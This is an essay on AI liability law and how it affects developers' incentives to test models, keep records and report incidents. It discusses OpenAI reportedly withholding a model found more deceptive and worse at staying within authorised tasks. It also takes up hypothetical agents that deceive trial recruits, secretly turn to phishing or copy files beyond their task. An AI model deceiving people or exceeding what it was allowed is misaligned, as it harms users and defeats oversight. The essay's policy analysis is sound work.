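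The private sample of 28 volunteers is far too small to settle the question, and people may not know that a lawyer's advice caused a change of priorities. The incident database has the opposite bias, because journalists and campaigners rarely hear of systems that were never launched.

Abandonment is often temporary. Chappidi and Singh left out many cases because the systems later returned. Uber, for instance, stopped testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners also expected their employers to revive a project when they had more time or staff.

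### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

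OpenAI's reported reason was its own safety standard, so the decision does not show whether the company feared a lawsuit or a future law. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT, and an agent that deceives users and exceeds its instructions could lead to more. Such an agent is also a poor product, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back.

The law has also made it harder to tell whether a developer is protecting users or complying with it. If the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is part of OpenAI's published safety framework, which California can enforce, a manager who insisted on meeting the standard was doing both.

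The timing is not very informative. The news came a day before OpenAI signed the White House accord, and after a summer when the company dealt with many incidents involving its agents. The EU's product liability cut-off gave OpenAI a reason to release the model before 9 December, but GPT-6.2 Astra's November release came before that date anyway.

Other evidence could help to tell legal fear from concern about safety:

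- **Internal use.** If OpenAI feared only customers' lawsuits, it could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra for its own work. If it thought the model dangerous, it would restrict it internally too.
- **The age of the standard.** A pass mark that OpenAI set before the test, and before the state laws, would suggest that engineers made the decision. One that appeared after a lawyer had seen the results would suggest otherwise.
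- **Partial release.** A company worried about liability might offer the model in countries with weaker liability law, or to business customers that agreed to bear the risk.
- **Records of the meeting.** Minutes and messages would show who argued for the delay and what they said.

OpenAI would have good reason to produce those records in court, because holding back a model that failed a safety test is strong evidence of reasonable care. It would be less eager to do so if the records showed that GPT-6.2 Astra had behaved the same way.

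## Which legal rules would encourage records and candour?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model will want to keep records of that decision because they would help it in court. Developers need more legal encouragement to keep records that would hurt them. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. Skipping the $1 million test costs the company $3 million on average, because only 30% of victims would win. Testing, and making the $40 million repair if needed, costs it $5 million on average. A useful rule has to close that $2 million gap without giving the company a reason to hide what it finds.

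### Requiring tests, records and audits

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory, as Ramakrishnan argues at the end of his defence of negligence law. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to empower independent firms or officials to check that work before harm occurs. In 2024 he suggested in *The Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature, but he has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

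Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules on what developers may do with AI and procedural rules on how they do it, such as duties to register models and assess their risks. They argue that thin evidence about AI's dangers may justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to adopt procedural rules at once, because those rules produce evidence. Nine of their fifteen proposed goals would require developers to write documents. If a company must describe its risks in writing, and courts and the public can read the description, it can no longer protect itself by staying silent. It has to manage the risks well enough for the description to look good. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors', which none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 allowed.

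In the example, a fine for every untested release closes the gap if it exceeds $2 million and regulators always notice. If they notice one case in four, the fine must exceed $8 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small, even if the company had promised the test in its safety framework.

The company could also choose a poor test. Suppose a $100,000 test catches one flaw in ten, and running any test lowers victims' chance of winning to 20%. The company then expects to pay $2.3 million, less than if it did nothing, and nine-tenths of the harm remains. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warns of such "accountability theatre" in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Outside auditors help only if they can reject a weak test. The Illinois auditors will check whether developers followed their own frameworks, so a developer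 that had promised only the $100,000 test would pass the audit by running it.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, objects to the whole approach. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls audits and impact assessments a weak proxy for preventing harm and a cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised even the most burdensome of these practices. The state frontier laws also exempt small companies from most of their requirements.

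Developers may fear that compulsory records will lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say it would happen only because the evidence had persuaded someone to act. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but it also confirms that developers have something to lose by keeping such records voluntarily.

A duty to disclose results can backfire if it comes without a duty to test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that such a duty may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If publishing a repaired flaw cost the company $20 million in lost sales, its average cost of testing would rise from $5 million to $7 million.

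### Penalties for not looking

Legislatures could instead make ignorance more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay penalties or extra damages if it had failed in one of these ways:

- It did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or did not take reasonable steps to do so.
- It did not employ independent experts to look for such risks periodically.
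- It caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used.

After a catastrophe, officers and directors could also be personally liable for compensation if the company had employed no independent experts or had not taken a precaution that a competitor took.

In the example, extra damages of two-thirds of the loss would make testing cost the company the same as not testing. But the company pays them only when a victim wins, and victims often lose because there is no test. If only 10% of victims won, the company would have to pay five times the loss for the two costs to be equal.

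Extra damages also have no further effect once the company has no money left to pay them. Personal liability can still work then, because directors have their own savings to lose. But companies usually insure their directors, so a legislature would have to restrict that insurance, and some capable people would then refuse to become directors.

The rule about competitors' precautions rewards a developer for publishing a good safeguard, because rivals that ignore it take on more legal risk. It also gives all developers a reason to want nobody to go first, although an agreement not to go first would probably break antitrust law.

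Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. Liability can even encourage risk-taking once a company is in trouble. Suppose a company worth $5 billion expects a court to order it to pay $8 billion next year. If it does nothing, its owners lose everything. If it rushes out a model with a 20% chance of earning $10 billion, they keep $7 billion when it succeeds, or $1.4 billion on average. A second disaster would cost them nothing more, because they would have lost everything anyway.

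### Protection for companies that report

Suppose a developer's agent has done $100 million of damage to other companies and nobody else knows whose agent it was. If the developer stays silent, the victims have a 30% chance of winning. If it reports the incident and the report becomes public, they have a 90% chance, so reporting adds $60 million to the developer's expected liability. State fines of $1 million to $3 million for failing to report are far too small to offset that.

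Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose safe harbours so that reporting does not itself create liability. Officials would receive the full report, while other developers and independent experts would receive an anonymised version. Only developers that contributed reports would receive any.

a16z wants similar protection for companies that promptly report failures to the Federal Trade Commission, and takes as its model a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. That law keeps the report and its drafts out of court but leaves a company's ordinary records open to plaintiffs. The distinction is important because, in the example, a company that could keep the finding itself out of court would release the model unrepaired.

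US aviation rules go further for incidents that hurt nobody. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it within ten days to NASA, which removes their names. If the aviation regulator later pursues the violation, it generally does not fine them or suspend their licences, provided there was no crime or accident. This works partly because a near miss leaves no victim who needs the report to claim compensation. The same approach would suit the case of the agent that copied files during testing, if the files belonged to the developer.

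Once someone has suffered a loss, secrecy that protects the developer harms the victim. The environmental audit policy of the 1990s avoided the worst of this problem by reducing fines and excluding violations that caused serious harm. A legislature could likewise waive fines for an AI developer that reports promptly, but leave it liable to its victims. The developer in the example would still lose $60 million by reporting, so the penalty for not reporting would have to be far larger than it is now.

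Some proposals would protect developers that follow a recognised standard. Courts already treat following industry practice as evidence of care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judge reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable.

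A full shield would remove that check, and it would be worth most to developers when the standard is weakest. If the standard in the example demands the $1 million test, no harm remains for the shield to cover, so the company still pays $5 million and still prefers not to test. If the standard demands only the $100,000 test, the company pays $500,000 on average and victims bear $9 million in uncompensated harm.

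### What California enacted

California's SB 813 originally included a shield of this kind. As AI Frontiers described it in June 2025, the bill would have protected developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026, along with a companion bill, AB 1405.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state agency will designate independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, credible methods and no ties to the companies they assess. The office's four-point summary does not mention protection from lawsuits. According to the software industry association BSA, which welcomed the changes, amendments in August removed a proposed state safety commission and state safety standards, and made clear that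 no developer has to hire a verifier.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. AB 1405 and SB 813 both define these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis.

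The two laws should help companies find competent auditors and make it harder to pass off a friendly consultant as one, but they do not make it more expensive to skip a test. The company in the example would pay for an audit only if the audit brought in at least $2 million, for instance from customers or insurers that insisted on one. OpenAI supported both bills and, Xinhua reports, also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

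### Damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, written during the 2024 debate over an earlier California safety bill, Gabriel Weil proposes a way to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, after failing to recruit enough people honestly, manipulates some into joining. A few suffer severe side effects and sue. Their losses are modest, but the case shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, and a more capable one might have done far worse. Weil would add punitive damages equal to the larger risk the company had taken.

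The size of disaster this approach can cover depends on how many smaller harms come first. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, each case has to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so courts that can collect $5 billion per case could cover a disaster of up to $5 trillion. If there are only ten, the limit is $50 billion. Weil concedes that the approach fails if such warnings are rare, and he would then consider requiring approval before release.

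This would give companies a much stronger reason to test. If a court valued the larger risk that the flaw revealed at $1 billion, the company that skipped the test would expect to pay $33 million instead of $3 million.

Near-miss damages could discourage candour just as strongly. A developer that discovered a minor incident would know that reporting it might cost a billion dollars. Near-miss damages would therefore need a reporting duty with severe penalties. They also conflict with aviation's approach of forgiving near misses so that people report them.

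The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to set a civil penalty, payable to the state, for releasing a system with such a flaw.

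### Strict liability or a presumption of fault

Weil also wants strict liability for frontier AI, and his disagreement with Ramakrishnan over it is narrower than it first appears. Weil compares a negligence case to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to ask only whether a developer took the usual precautions. Ramakrishnan agrees that courts seldom question the decision to drive, but says this is because society accepts ordinary driving, whereas no such custom excuses releasing a model that might steal or encourage suicide.

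Weil's and Ramakrishnan's proposals would both make it easier for victims to win when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, describes a Rhode Island bill he helped design. Under the bill, if a user asks an agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly turns to phishing, the developer would have to pay, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the phishing. Ramakrishnan would let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. He also raises a stronger rule under which the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

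For record-keeping, that stronger version has an advantage, because a developer with no records cannot prove that it was careful. Suppose it loses 80% of cases if it never tested, and 40% if it can show that it tested and repaired the model but some harm remained. Under ordinary negligence, suppose that victims win 30% of cases either way, because juries give the company more credit for an honest repair than the earlier example of a partial repair assumed. The table gives the company's expected costs, assuming that victims can always prove which model hurt them:

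| Rule | No test | Test, and the repair removes all harm | Test, and the repair removes half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $3m | $5m | $6.5m |
| Strict liability | $10m | $5m | $10m |
| Negligence, developer must prove care | $8m | $5m | $7m |

Strict liability works well when a repair removes all the harm. When the repair removes only half, the company gains nothing by testing, because the test and repair cost as much as the harm they prevent. But the test also produces knowledge that other developers and regulators can use, which is a reason to favour the rule that rewards testing.

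Ramakrishnan adds that the liability rule can affect who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell executives that careful testing may save the company from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can no longer make that argument, and decisions may pass to people who worry less about risk.

### One national rule

Industry supporters often argue that certainty matters more than the choice of liability rule. Frazier points out that more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states, were under consideration by June 2025, and that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology by accident. He wants Congress to set one rule for the country. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2025) objects to special rules for AI at any level of government, arguing that they deter its use and favour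 large companies. He would apply ordinary law on discrimination, fraud and negligence.

The House draft of June 2026 would provide partial national certainty by barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, Law360 reported. The effect on records would depend on how courts read that phrase. A general negligence rule does not obviously target AI, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked a patient's lawsuit over a catheter. If courts read an AI statute as broadly, the company in the example would expect to pay nothing for skipping the test. An explicit exception for injury claims would prevent this.

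A three-year pause also creates a new cut-off date. If developers expect states to pass laws when it ends, and expect those laws to exempt older models, they have a reason to release models before then.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum, sees AI companies' demand for certainty as a demand for exemption. She notes that they want to block state laws, answer to a new agency of their own and escape antitrust law, while warning that their products could be catastrophic. She blames an industry culture that grew up under Section 230, a thin understanding of law, and the trillions of dollars that immunity might be worth. She would strengthen existing law and give private citizens and whistleblowers more rights to sue, so that a company could still be held accountable after winning over federal officials. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules,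 but says that a moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them would leave companies with no accountability. He also argues that strict liability would not create a patchwork of state requirements, because companies would not have to follow different procedures in each state.

Both sides say that existing law should apply, but they disagree about who may enforce it. a16z suggests having public officials, instead of private plaintiffs, bring claims over AI development, and wants procedures for ending weak cases early. This would spare small companies ruinous legal bills. It would also reduce discovery, through which the public learned of 3M's instruction not to write things down. If victims of untested models won only 10% of the time as a result, the expected cost of skipping the test would fall to $1 million.

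a16z suggests barring claims made more than a fixed time after a product's release. One of its models is a 1994 law that does this for small aircraft after eighteen years, except where the manufacturer knowingly concealed relevant safety information from the aviation regulator. An AI law with the same exception would be a useful compromise, offering developers certainty in exchange for candour.

The senators who called for civil and criminal liability in September 2026 would move in the opposite direction from the House draft. They argue that liability would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360. Criminal liability would make it riskier to ignore a danger. It could also make engineers afraid to record findings that prosecutors might use against them, unless Congress limited criminal liability to conduct such as wilful blindness and gave credit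 for early reports.

### Rules that apply from the day of their announcement

Developers can act in the months before any new rule takes effect. Tax authorities have long had this problem, since taxpayers rush to use a loophole as soon as they hear it will close. One solution is to announce that the new rule, once passed, will apply from the day of the announcement. US law lets the Treasury backdate tax regulations to the day it published a notice that substantially described them.

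In the earlier example, a developer would give up as much as six weeks of testing to release an agent before the European Union's liability cut-off. If the cut-off had been the day of the announcement, it would not have given the developer a reason to hurry.

The same method protects records. Suppose a committee announces a retention rule on 1 March 2027 and the law passes on 1 May 2028. A developer that deletes its logs after ninety days would then have no logs from before February 2028. If the bill imposed a $1 million penalty for deleting any logs after the announcement, and keeping them cost $50,000, the developer would keep them if it thought the bill had more than a 5% chance of passing.

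The Supreme Court has allowed laws to apply retroactively over fairly short periods. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the executor of an estate had used a badly drafted tax deduction in December 1986 to save $2.5 million. The tax authority announced a narrower reading the next month, and Congress wrote it into law in December 1987 with effect from October 1986. The Court upheld the change because Congress had acted promptly and backdated it by only a modest period. The EU's Court of Justice also allowed backdating in *Stichting Goed Wonen* (2005), where the Dutch government had announced a tax change in a press release and later made the law effective from that day. The court required a strong public reason and a warning clear enough for businesses to understand the consequences.

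Criminal penalties could not apply retroactively in this way. A civil fine for deleting logs before the law passed would also be open to challenge, because it would punish an act that was lawful at the time. It would be legally safer for Congress to let juries presume that the missing logs were unfavourable and to say expressly that this covers deletions after the announcement. The express wording would also settle whether the rule applies to deletions before enactment, which *Landgraf* leaves open when a statute is silent.

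The fairness problem is harder to solve, because developers would have to obey a text that might change or never pass, like the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. In the United States any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so if a sponsor's announcement were enough to bind companies, they could face dozens of contradictory drafts. Congress could instead give one agency the Treasury's power for record-keeping rules only, with the duty lapsing if no final rule followed within a year. Keeping a log for a year that nobody asks to see is a small burden, and does much less harm to a developer and its customers than delaying a useful model for a year because of a rule that never arrives.
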